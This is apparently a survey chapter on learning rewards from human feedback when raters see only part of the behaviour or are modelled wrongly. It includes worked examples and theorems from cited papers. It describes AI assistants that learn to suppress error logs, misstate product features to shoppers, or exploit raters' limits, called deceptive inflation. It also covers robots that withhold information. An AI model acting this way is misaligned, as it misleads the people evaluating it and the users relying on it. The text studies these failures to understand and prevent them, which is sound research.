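### Rating behaviour seen only in part

When a person compares two clips, the learner knows which options they had, but the clips may not show everything that matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the person sees only part of the behaviour and the learner assumes they saw all of it.

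In the main example, an AI assistant installs software and a person reads the log. The assistant has to install graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets other programs use the graphics chip. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also add a command that suppresses error messages, so that a successful installation still appears in the log but a failed one does not. The person dislikes hidden failures, so a hidden failure subtracts 1 more point than a visible one.

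Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the person thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped after installing the drivers, for a return of 1, or that it failed to install CUDA and hid the error, for a return of −5. The person therefore expects an average return of −2. A log with an error message means a return of −4, so the person prefers the log that doesn't mention CUDA.

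Lang and colleagues assume that the person follows the Boltzmann rule, using these averages in place of the true returns. A learner that thinks the person saw everything will then infer the averages. If s is what happened, o(s) is what the person saw, and B is the probability the person gives to each possible explanation s′, the learned return is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

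The learner trains the assistant to maximise this apparent return. The table shows the result for the case above and for a second case, where the installation is harder and the person more suspicious. In the second case, the installation succeeds 10% of the time, and the person thinks a silent log means a hidden failure 90% of the time.

| Assistant's policy | True return (easy) | Apparent return (easy) | True return (hard) | Apparent return (hard) |
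|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the installation is easy, the assistant should log its errors, but it learns to hide them. When the installation is hard, it should stop after installing the drivers. Instead, it learns to make a doomed attempt at installing CUDA with full error messages, because the person would suspect it of hiding a failure if it stopped.

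Making the person more suspicious can help in the easy case. If the person thinks a silent log means a hidden failure more than five times in six, the assistant learns to log its errors. But when the installation succeeds sometimes but less than a third of the time, no level of suspicion produces the right policy. Hiding errors always looks better to the person than stopping, because a hidden failure looks the same as stopping and a success looks much better.

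### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues call the two faults *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*. They define the overestimation error of some behaviour as the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the same thing in the other direction. Both definitions compare the learned policy with the best one:

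- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent return.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true return.

The first definition doesn't require an intent to deceive. The second covers behaviour that informs the person but gives up more than the information is worth. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly hour with an advisor describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

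They prove that if training produces a policy that is worse than the best one, it must show at least one of these faults, provided that the best policy does not also have the highest apparent return. The proof starts from the fact that, for any policy,

$$\text{apparent return} - \text{true return} = \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation}$$

The learned policy has a higher apparent return than the best policy but a lower true return, so apparent return minus true return is larger for the learned policy. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the learned policy must produce more overestimation or less underestimation. In the easy installation, true return falls by 0.5 and apparent return rises by 1, and overestimation rises by 1.5. In the hard installation, true return falls by 3.5 and apparent return rises by 1.9, and underestimation falls by 5.4.

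The theorem assumes unlimited feedback and that each state always looks the same to the person. It describes the form a failure must take, but not how likely or severe the failure is. For some returns and beliefs, the learner still finds the best policy.

A person can't always prevent the failure by answering more cleverly. In a case adapted from another of the paper's examples, a robot can clean under the sofa, sit there without cleaning, or stay in the hall. The owner sees only whether it is under the sofa. When it tries to clean, it occasionally gets stuck in the hall. No pattern of answers makes cleaning the best choice. If the owner's answers favour seeing the robot under the sofa, sitting there is the surest way to earn the reward, and if they favour the hall, the robot stays in the hall.

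The problem would disappear if the person knew the robot's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about what it was likely to have done, because their estimates would then be right on average. Lang and colleagues consider these conditions unrealistic.

### When the correct model is not enough

If the learner knows exactly what the person sees and what they believe on seeing it, it can treat the person's answer as a judgment of what they thought had happened. This works only if the answers contain enough information.

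The person's answers depend on the average return they expect from each log. If another return function would give the same average for every log, the person would answer the same way, and no amount of feedback could rule it out. If **B** is the table of the person's beliefs and G is a return function, **B**G lists these averages. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function fits unlimited feedback if and only if it equals the true one plus a constant plus some G′, where **B**G′ = 0 and G′ is the return function of some reward function. If the only such G′ is zero, the feedback determines the return function up to a constant, which does not affect the choice of policy.

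The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log entry whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the person thinks the two cases are equally likely, the learner can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from their answers. Both true values are 10, but −10 for a success with error messages switched on and 30 for a success with them switched off would fit the answers equally well. With those values, hiding errors on the easy installation would be worth 13 and logging them would be worth −6.5, so a learner with a perfect human model could still train the assistant to hide its errors.

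In a second example, the assistant installs the programming language Python and then a package called NumPy. By default, a successful NumPy installation writes nothing in the log, so the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after Python. But here the feedback is sufficient, because the steps involved in stopping also occur in other logs, and the learner can use those to work out what stopping is worth. It can then subtract this from the average for the ambiguous log to find the value of a silent success.

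Lang and colleagues tested both examples in simulation, with two settings for each. The ordinary learner never found the best policy. The learner that modelled the person's view found it in three of the four tests, though the researchers attributed one success to luck because the feedback had left the return undetermined. It failed in the easy CUDA installation test, where the assistant still hid its errors. They also describe a case in which a return function that fits the feedback perfectly leads to worse behaviour than ignoring the limits of the person's view.

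In practice, the learner's model of the person's beliefs will be approximately right at best. Lang and colleagues prove that if the feedback is sufficient, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a similar error that starts in the assumed transition dynamics. If these are slightly wrong, so are the beliefs about hidden states, and the learner then misestimates the features of each course of behaviour when it fits a reward to the comparisons.

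### Raters who see everything but cannot judge it

A rater can watch everything an agent does and still be wrong about what happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered between the ball and the camera, and raters approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. In other cases the rater lacks expertise, as when a person reads every line of a mathematical proof but can't tell whether it is correct.

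Lang and Forré doubt the earlier theory's assumption that people assign probabilities to everything that might have happened. In their model, a person believes that certain features are present to some degree and adds up how much they like each one. The learner must work out the value of each feature from ratings that depend on what the person believed was there.

In one example, a person rates four pieces of computer code by whether they work, whether they are simple, and whether they have syntax errors or security vulnerabilities. One piece has a vulnerability that the person doesn't notice. Since the person never thinks they are looking at a vulnerability, their ratings give no information about how much they mind one, and a learner could conclude that vulnerabilities are good.

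Adding a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that the person does notice, fixes this as long as the learner knows which vulnerability they missed. Suppose working code is worth 4 to the person and a vulnerability −10. They rate the working code −6 when they notice its vulnerability and 4 when they miss it. A learner that knows which one they missed can recover the −10. A learner that assumes they noticed both treats the two pieces of code as equivalent, with ratings of −6 and 4. If it fits the ratings by least squares, it predicts their average, −1, for both and estimates the vulnerability at −5.

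Nobody can list all of a person's concepts and beliefs, so Lang and Forré also ask when a rougher model would be enough. They prove that a rougher model is enough if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model could produce, and if the feedback leaves no ambiguity under the rougher model. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this.

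Some evidence, though disputed, suggests that training exploits raters' limits. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had three minutes to check an answer about a long text or ten minutes to check a program. After the models were trained, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs, although the models had barely improved. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, attribute much of this to major bugs in the training setup. The software had cut most of the texts so short that the model could not have found the answer. When they fixed one of the experiments, accuracy rose with training, though they did not repeat the tests on people. Wen and colleagues reply that such cuts are common in practice.

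Developers may not know how reliable their raters are. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which did not report how often raters agreed. Even perfect agreement would not show that raters are reliable, because they could all miss the same vulnerability.

### Consequences that come later

A rater who judges advice as soon as they receive it can't see how it turns out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant that told customers about products. One learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulation showed whether the purchase met the customer's needs. A language model played the customer during training.

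Liang and colleagues then tested the assistants with 200 people, whose task was to buy a product with a particular feature. Utility was −1 for a product without the feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
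| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two assistants until they learned what they had bought. The assistant trained on immediate ratings did worse than if everyone had bought nothing. In one example, a customer needed a certain screen resolution, and the assistant said that two products had it when neither did. This is deceptive inflation in practice, although the shop was artificial and the training feedback did not come from people.

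The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfectly accurate. They come from a model that doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by raising the customer's hopes. Liang and colleagues note that more complex decisions with long-term consequences may need a more elaborate simulation.

### Hiding information to help

The assistants above hide things because the learner has misunderstood what people want. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even a robot that fully shares the person's goals can have reasons to limit what they see. One reason is to communicate something only the robot knows, using what it hides as a signal when it has no other way to pass the information on. Another is to learn the person's tastes. For example, the robot might hide the prices of two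 products to see which one the person would choose on quality. This second reason disappears if the person can tell the robot what they like.

A third reason comes from the Boltzmann rule. Suppose one option is better than another by either 3 or 9, with equal probability. Under the rule with β = 1, a person who knows that the gap is 3 picks the worse option 4.7% of the time. A person who doesn't know which gap applies acts on the average, 6, and picks the worse option 0.25% of the time. Hiding the size of the gap reduces the average loss from about 0.07 to 0.015, so a helpful robot that uses this rule to predict the person's choices will hide it. If the person in fact makes mistakes at a constant rate, whatever the gap, the robot has withheld the information without reducing the average loss.

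## How can a small error in the human model become a large error in the learned reward?

Suppose the household robot's owner compares clips of it doing chores with clips of it standing idle. The owner values a clean load of dishes at 10 and a swept floor at 5, relative to an idle robot. They follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, except that in one of every 100 comparisons their attention wanders and they pick a clip at random. The learner assumes the owner always follows the Boltzmann rule, and it has unlimited answers to learn from.

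Half of the random picks go to the idle robot, so the owner prefers the dishes with probability

$$0.99 \times \text{logistic}(10) + 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.995$$

The odds are about 197 to 1. The natural logarithm of 197 is 5.3, so the learner estimates the gap at 5.3 instead of 10. For the floor, the odds are 85 to 1 and the estimate is 4.4 instead of 5. The owner values the dishes twice as much as the floor, but the learner infers that the owner values them only about 1.2 times as much.

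Suppose the robot has time to wash two loads of dishes or sweep three floors. The owner would get 20 from the dishes and 15 from the floors. The learner estimates that the dishes are worth 10.6 and the floors 13.3, so the robot sweeps.

The human model behind this mistake is very accurate. It predicts that the owner will prefer the idle robot over clean dishes about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the owner does so about once in 198. The KL divergence is about 0.019 *nats* (the unit used with natural logarithms), so the model typically gives the owner's answer a probability only 2% lower than the true one. For the floor, the divergence is 0.0015 nats.

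The slips limit how large a reward gap the learner can infer. However much the owner prefers one clip, they pick the other at least once in 200 comparisons, so the learner never estimates a gap above 5.3. For the owner of the heirloom rug, who answered at random one time in ten, the limit was 2.9. The slips reduce the estimates of large gaps more than those of small ones, which changes the ratio between them. An error in β would only have rescaled the estimates, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and left the ratio unchanged.

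Psychologists call such slips *lapses*. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts only errors that would remain however clear the evidence became, since people can also get an easy question wrong because of poor sight or hearing. In an object-recognition experiment, *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* estimated that people guessed at random about 10% of the time, the same rate Christiano and colleagues assumed for their raters. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models annotators as either fully committed or labelling at random. Allowing for slips did not help Knox and colleagues predict the van drivers' choices, but those choices were hard to predict anyway, and slips are easiest to detect when the right answer is obvious.

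### Two measures of the model's error

Hong and colleagues proved that a human model close to the truth does not, in general, guarantee a learned reward close to the truth, but that it does under an extra assumption.

In their setup, the reward function depends on one or more unknown numbers, called *parameters* and written θ. In the chores example, these are the values of the dishes and the floor. The true parameters are θ* and the learner's estimate is θ̃. The reward error is the squared distance between them, so an estimate of 5.3 for a true value of 10 has an error of about 22. They did not measure how badly a robot would behave with the learned reward, because that depends on the environment, and someone could always design one in which a small reward error makes the robot behave much worse.

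They measure the error in the human model by its worst and its average KL divergence. If π* is the person's actual policy and π̃ is the policy the model predicts, the *worst-case policy divergence* is

$$d^{\text{wc}} = \sup_{\theta}\,\sup_{s}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta)\big)$$

where "sup" means the largest value over all candidate rewards θ and all states s. The *weighted policy divergence* is

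$$d^{\text{w}} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

where the average runs over the states s that the person visits.

If the owner makes the two kinds of comparison equally often, the weighted divergence is about 0.01. The worst-case divergence depends on which rewards the designer thinks possible. If a chore could be worth 100, the worst-case divergence is 0.47, because a plain Boltzmann chooser would practically never get such a comparison wrong, while the owner still gets it wrong once in 200 times.

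Hong and colleagues use the worst-case divergence for their negative result, to show that even a model that is accurate everywhere can mislead. They use the weighted divergence for their positive result. It is never larger than the worst-case divergence, so it gives a tighter guarantee.

### A person constructed to mislead

Hong and colleagues prove their negative result for tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed human model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the worst-case divergence, however small, there could be a person who stays within that limit but whose true reward is far from the one the learner infers.

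To rule out bad luck, they require every observed action to be the person's most likely action in that state. They say the squared error is more than half the largest possible squared distance between two candidate rewards, but the correct fraction is a quarter. If the learner's estimate lies in the middle of the range, no candidate is more than half the range away, so the squared error is at most a quarter of the squared range.

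The proof starts from the observed actions, which together with the learner's model determine its estimate, θ̃. For a reward θ* far from θ̃, we can construct a person who behaves exactly as the model predicts under every other reward. Under θ*, the person also behaves as predicted, except for a tall, narrow spike of probability at each action in the data. The spikes can be made as narrow as we like, so the person's overall behaviour hardly changes and the divergence stays small. The learner's model has no spikes, so the learner still infers θ̃ when the true reward is θ*.

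In Hong and colleagues' example, the person makes a single choice, which could be the setting of a dial between 0 and 1. The reward for setting a is

$$r(a;\theta) = a^{\theta}(1-a)^{1-\theta}$$

so low settings are best when θ is near 0 and high settings are best when θ is near 1. The person is Boltzmann-rational unless θ is below 0.001. In that case, they are also a billion times likelier than the Boltzmann rule predicts to choose a setting within a tiny window.

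Suppose the window is centred on 0.999 and is a trillionth of the dial wide. A person with θ near 0 picks a setting in the window about once in 1,700 choices, and the divergence is 0.011, less than for the dishes. If the only choice the learner sees is 0.999, it infers that θ is near 1, almost as far from the truth as it could be. Hong and colleagues put the window at exactly 1, but the example fails there because the reward is 0 for every θ below 1.

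Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely to happen in practice. The person's quirk has to match the observed actions exactly, and settings just outside the window are no likelier than the model predicts. The setting 0.999 is the person's "most likely" action only in the sense that the probability is most concentrated there. A hundred of their ordinary choices would typically favour a θ near 0 over one near 1 by millions to one. The coincidence becomes less likely with more data. If ten observed actions each had a spike, and the person's choices landed in a spike once in 1,700 times, the chance of all ten landing in spikes would be about 1 in 10³².

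The theorem shows that a small divergence alone does not guarantee a small error in the learned reward. It doesn't show how often reward learning fails. Later papers sometimes cite only this half of the work. For example, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites it for the claim that arbitrarily small model errors can cause almost arbitrarily large reward errors.

The proof doesn't apply to a choice between two clips, because it depends on a narrow spike that can't occur there. With only two options, a small divergence keeps the predicted probabilities close to the true ones. But the learner converts those probabilities into rewards, and a difference of half a percentage point can be enough to halve an estimate, as in the example of the owner's slips.

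### A guarantee based on curvature

The positive result is the inequality

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; d^{\text{w}}$$

The left side is the expected squared reward error, and the right side is the weighted divergence multiplied by 2/c. The constant c measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves as the candidate reward changes. If it curves sharply, a wrong reward fits the person's choices noticeably worse than the best-fitting one, which limits the error in the learned reward. If the log-likelihood is nearly flat, very different rewards fit almost equally well.

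Let ℓ(θ) be the average log-probability that the assumed model gives to the person's choices if the reward parameters are θ. With unlimited data, the learner picks θ̃, the value of θ that maximizes ℓ.

1. The function ℓ falls away from its peak at least as fast as a parabola with curvature c. So moving from θ̃ to the true parameters lowers it by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖².
2. No predictions can have a higher average log-probability than the person's true choice probabilities do. This fact is called *Gibbs' inequality*, and it means that the peak ℓ(θ̃) is no higher than the score of the true probabilities.
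3. The drop from the peak to ℓ(θ*) is therefore no larger than the drop from the true probabilities' score to ℓ(θ*). That second drop is the weighted KL divergence, by definition.

Together, these give

$$\frac{c}{2}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \ell(\tilde\theta) - \ell(\theta^*) \;\le\; d^{\text{w}}$$

and multiplying by 2/c gives the theorem.

This argument needs the curvature condition only for the assumed model, whereas Hong and colleagues also impose it on the person's real policy. Their proof has a gap, because they mistake a term for a KL divergence and drop it as nonnegative. The term compares probabilities under the reward θ̃ but averages over choices the person made under θ*, so it can be negative.

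*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that a Bradley–Terry learner fitted to comparisons minimises a divergence that weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. The divergence in the guarantee is therefore an average over the questions that designers happened to ask.

Hong and colleagues describe the bound as linear, meaning that the squared error is at most proportional to the divergence. The error itself can therefore grow as the square root of the divergence. If c is 1, a divergence of 0.01 allows the estimate to be off by 0.14, and the designers would have to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve that limit.

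### When does the curvature condition hold?

Hong and colleagues illustrate the condition with ice cream. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never lead them to prefer vanilla. More generally, if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further should not make the action attractive again.

Sensible behaviour can break this rule. In the paper's counterexample, a three-by-three grid, going up from the centre is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. A person who often goes up is therefore likely to have a low θ or a high one, so the log-likelihood has a peak at each end of the range. A small error in the model could then move the estimate from one end to the other.

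The condition holds more easily when each option's value is a weighted sum of known features. With the Boltzmann rule, the log-likelihood then never curves upwards, although it can become almost flat. If a neural network computes the value instead, the log-likelihood may curve upwards. Two networks can also compute the same reward function with quite different weights, so the distance between their parameters is a poor measure of how much their learned rewards differ. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticise both the squared distance and the curvature condition and reach the opposite conclusion, that very mild errors in the human model can cause very large errors in the learned reward.

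### Nearly certain choices

In the chores example, the curvature condition holds, but c is so small that the guarantee is useless. For a single comparison under the Bradley–Terry model, the curvature is q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability of choosing the better option. The curvature peaks at 0.25 when q is 0.5 and approaches zero as q approaches 0 or 1.

The table varies the gap between options for the same owner, who slips once in 100 comparisons. It uses the lowest curvature between the estimated gap and the true gap.

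| True gap | Learner's estimate | KL divergence | Curvature c | Actual error | Largest error the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.96 | 0.00007 | 0.105 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 0.0015 | 0.0066 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 0.019 | 0.000045 | 4.7 | 29 |

For a gap of 2, the guarantee is almost exact. For a gap of 10, it allows any estimate from −19 to 39, so the learner could conclude that the owner hates clean dishes. A designer would get an even weaker guarantee, because they don't know the true gap and must use the lowest curvature over all the gaps they consider possible. If they set no upper limit on the gap, c is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

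*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a bound of the same form for errors in a policy's log-probabilities. This bound replaces c with the smallest probability that the policies give to any action, so it also becomes very loose when some actions are very unlikely.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in learners whose human model is correct but whose data are limited. The error in an estimated reward is roughly the error in the predicted preference divided by the slope of the logistic curve, which is again q(1 − q). The reward error can therefore exceed the preference error by a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

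An error in one near-certain preference can also spoil predictions about other pairs. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, give an example with three options. People prefer A to B 99% of the time, and B to C only 2% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these figures imply that they prefer A to C 67% of the time. Now suppose two training runs both learn the second figure correctly but miss the first by about 1% in opposite directions, at 99.99% and 98.01%. One run then predicts that people almost always prefer A to C, at 99.5%, and the other predicts an even split. (The paper gives the higher figure as 96%, but its formula yields 99.5%.)

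Such extreme sensitivity occurs for only a small share of possible preferences. According to a formula in the same paper, if the two known preferences were equally likely to take any values, an error in the first would grow more than twofold in about 7% of cases and more than tenfold in about 0.3%. Real comparisons may produce these sensitive cases more often than that, because asking people to compare something good with something useless yields this kind of data.

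Adding comparisons between options closer in value reduces the error. Suppose the owner also compares a load of dishes directly with a swept floor, as often as they compare each with an idle robot. The true gap is 5, so they pick the dishes 98.8% of the time. Under the old estimates of 5.3 and 4.4, they would do so only 70% of the time, so the learner has to revise those estimates. The best fit to all three comparisons is 8.2 for the dishes and 4.1 for the floor. Both are too low, but the ratio is 2 to 1 again, and the robot washes the dishes. The ratio is exactly right only because the floor is worth exactly half as much as the dishes.

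Adding slips to the human model helps only if the designer knows how common they are. Suppose the designer assumed one slip in 100 comparisons. If the owner actually slipped twice in 100, the learner would again estimate the gaps at 5.3 and 4.4. If the owner instead slipped once in 200, the dishes would win more often than the model allows for any finite gap, and the estimate would grow without limit.

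### From biases to divergences

A designer is more likely to have a guess about a person's biases than about a KL divergence, so Hong and colleagues work out how large a divergence two biases can cause. They assume that the person and the model both follow the Boltzmann rule, but that the person calculates the values of actions with a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities.

For short-sightedness, suppose the person discounts by γ* and the model assumes γ̃. If there are |A| actions and no reward is larger than R in size, then

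$$d^{\text{w}} \;\le\; \frac{2\,|A|\,R}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

For false beliefs about how the world works, let Δ be the largest total difference, for any state and action, between the transition probabilities the person believes in and the true ones. Then

$$d^{\text{w}} \;\le\; \frac{2\,|A|\,R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\Delta$$

Substituting these into the stability theorem gives a bound on the squared reward error that shrinks to zero as the bias does. So if the curvature condition holds, the learned reward approaches the correct one as the designer's estimate of a person's discount factor approaches the true value.

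The bounds are too loose to give much guidance on how accurate the human model must be. With five actions, rewards of at most 3, and an assumed discount factor of 0.98 when the person's is actually 0.97, the first formula allows a divergence of 500 nats. A model that gave every action at least a 1% chance could not have a divergence above 4.6 nats, however wrong it was. The bounds are so loose because 1 − γ appears twice in the denominator, and a patient planner's discount factor γ is close to 1.

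### Simulated biases

The theorems don't show what happens with ordinary biases, so Hong and colleagues ran experiments. They started with three 8-by-4 gridworlds. The agent gets a reward of 3 for reaching the goal. A waypoint traps it with a reward of 1, and lava traps it with no reward. Three moves in ten go in an unintended direction. The learner knows everything except the value of the goal, and it considers 64 candidate values between 1 and 4. The researchers calculated how often the simulated person would visit each square instead of sampling demonstrations, so the results contain no sampling error.

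In one experiment, the simulated person had an illusion of control and underestimated how often moves go wrong, so they would head for the distant goal past the lava even when the waypoint was close and safe. In another, the person was short-sighted and overvalued the waypoint. The learner assumed the person had neither bias.

In all three gridworlds, the reward error grew at most in proportion to the divergence, and a small divergence never produced a large error. The divergence also predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did. The same false belief about stray moves caused a larger reward error in one gridworld than in the others, but it also caused a larger divergence there.

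The researchers then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad with thrusters. The learner had to infer the pad's location from how the craft flew, using 10,000 observations at a time. Some simulated pilots misjudged how much the thrusters accelerate the craft, used too little power and fell short of the pad. Others were still learning to fly, which the researchers simulated by stopping a program's training early. The learner assumed the pilot was near-optimal. Again, the reward error stayed small when the divergence was small.

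### Data from ten people

For the last experiment, ten people played a version of Lunar Lander with simpler controls. They tended not to allow for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate all the players' flights combined and used the network as the true human policy.

They gave the learner a series of human models, each a mixture of this network and a near-optimal pilot. As the network's share rose, both the divergence and the reward error fell. They got a similar result when they kept the near-optimal pilot as the human model and instead gradually made the simulated person more like the real players.

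The researchers had set the location of the pad, so they knew the true reward, which is rarely possible with real people. The players also made their own mistakes rather than ones a theorist had chosen. The experiments are therefore good evidence that ordinary clumsiness does not behave like the spikes in the negative theorem.

But in each task the learner had to estimate only one number, within a narrow range. Its estimate could be off by at most 2 for the goal's value and by at most the width of the screen for the pad's position, so the tasks ruled out very large errors. With only one unknown, the learner also couldn't get the ratio between two goods wrong, as it did with the dishes and the floor. The researchers measured divergence and reward error but not curvature, so the results are consistent with the stability theorem but don't show that its condition holds.

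The series of mixtures was also certain to end at the true policy, because that was one of the policies being mixed. A mixture that gives the true policy half the weight gives every action at least half its true probability, so its divergence can't exceed 0.69. Real designers don't have the true policy to mix in, so they might greatly improve a model's average accuracy while it remained wrong about near-certain choices. The learner's data also came from the imitating network, so it lacks any quirks of the ten players that the network failed to copy.

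Chan and colleagues were more pessimistic about wrongly assuming the Boltzmann rule, partly because they scored the learner by the probability it gave to the exact true reward. If the goal was worth 3, a learner that was almost certain it was worth 2.9 would score very badly on this measure but very well on squared distance.

They also studied much stronger biases. In the example of the short-sighted skater, the Boltzmann model's divergence was 14 nats, more than 700 times the divergence for the dishes. The stability theorem would not have guaranteed a small error there either.

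## Which errors in the human model can a learner survive?

Hong and colleagues measure how large an error in the human model is, whatever its cause. Skalse and Abate ask which kinds of error do harm. In their framework, f is again the rule by which the learner assumes the person turns a reward function into behaviour, and g is the rule the person really follows. In the 2024 version, Skalse and Abate call f *ε-robust* to g if

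$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; d(R_1, R_2) \le \epsilon$$

for every pair of reward functions, where R₂ is what the person wants, R₁ is what the learner infers, and d is a distance between them. A single pair that is too far apart is enough for f to fail.

The definition also has two technical conditions. First, the model f must pass the same test when the person does follow f. This excludes cases where f passes only because the person's departures from f happen to avoid its weaknesses. Second, the person must never do anything to which f assigns zero probability, because nobody can say in general how a learner would respond to data that is impossible under its model.

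### How close are two reward functions?

Hong and colleagues used the squared distance between parameters. Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be far apart numerically but equivalent in practice, or close numerically but very different in practice. Suppose the household robot repeatedly decides whether to wash dishes, sweep the floor or stand idle, and its owner values these at 10, 5 and 0. Doubling the values to 20, 10 and 0 moves them a distance of 11.2 but doesn't change how any policies rank. The values 0.01, 0.005 and 0 are only 0.022 away from −0.01, −0.005 and 0, yet the two sets rank all policies in opposite orders.

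In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if a combination of three changes turns one into the other:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- *potential shaping*, which moves reward earlier or later in time
- *S′-redistribution*, which raises the reward for one outcome of an action and lowers it for another, so that the action's average reward stays the same

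The distance they adopted in 2024, called *STARC*, ignores all three. From all the versions of a reward function that differ only by shaping and redistribution, it takes the one with the smallest numbers (in the sum-of-squares sense) and rescales it to length 1. If s(R) is the result, then

$$d(R_1, R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|s(R_1) - s(R_2)\|$$

With one state, as in the chores example, this means subtracting the average value and rescaling. From the owner who erred once in 100 comparisons, the learner inferred values of 5.3 for washing the dishes, 4.4 for sweeping and 0 for idling. The true values are 10, 5 and 0, and the STARC distance between the two sets is 0.18. Both sets rank washing the dishes first, but they rank some other behaviours differently. The owner is indifferent between a robot that always sweeps and one that washes half the time and idles the other half, whereas under the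 learned values the first is worth 4.4 and the second 2.65.

A STARC distance of 0 means that the two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that gives every policy the same value is 0.5 away from any that doesn't, and almost all pairs of reward functions are close to 0.5 apart. If a robot switches to a policy that scores at least as high under the learned reward, the person's loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies for them, is at most a constant times the distance. For some switch, the loss is also at least a smaller constant times the distance. A small STARC distance is therefore sufficient and necessary for a low worst-case loss. EPIC, an older and more popular measure, lacks this property, because redistribution alone can produce two equivalent reward functions whose EPIC distance is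 almost the maximum.

### Errors the Boltzmann rule tolerates

A learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule can be completely wrong about the noise level β and still rank every policy correctly, because a wrong β only rescales the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that this holds even if β depends on what the person wants, as it would for someone who chooses more carefully when the outcome matters more to them. But β must be the same in every situation. The owner who slips behaves as if β were 0.88 for the floor and 0.53 for the dishes, which is why the learner got their ratio wrong.

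A second result makes weaker assumptions and covers many more people. If the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action most often, the Boltzmann learner finds a reward function with the same optimal policies as the person's own, however badly the rule describes their mistakes. This is because the learner infers an action's value from how often the person takes it, so it ranks their most frequent action as the best. The reward function may rank mediocre policies wrongly and still be right about the best one. *Supervised Reward Inference* therefore overstates this work when it says it shows that a wrong human model almost always produces a wrong reward function.

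The slipping owner meets this condition, yet in the earlier example the robot swept three floors when it should have washed two loads of dishes. The owner had never been offered that choice, and the guarantee covers only decisions the learner has watched the person make. For those decisions, a robot could do equally well by copying the person's most frequent action, without learning a reward function.

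The condition is also necessary. If the person's most likely action isn't the best one, as when the short-sighted skater walks to the nearer reward, the learner wrongly infers that the action shows what the person wants.

Skalse and Abate give an exact criterion for the ranking of all policies. A Boltzmann learner stays within ε of the truth if and only if the person always behaves like a Boltzmann-rational person whose reward function is within ε of the real person's. The learner can therefore survive a bias that affects behavior in the same way as a slightly different reward function would.

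### Less forgiving models

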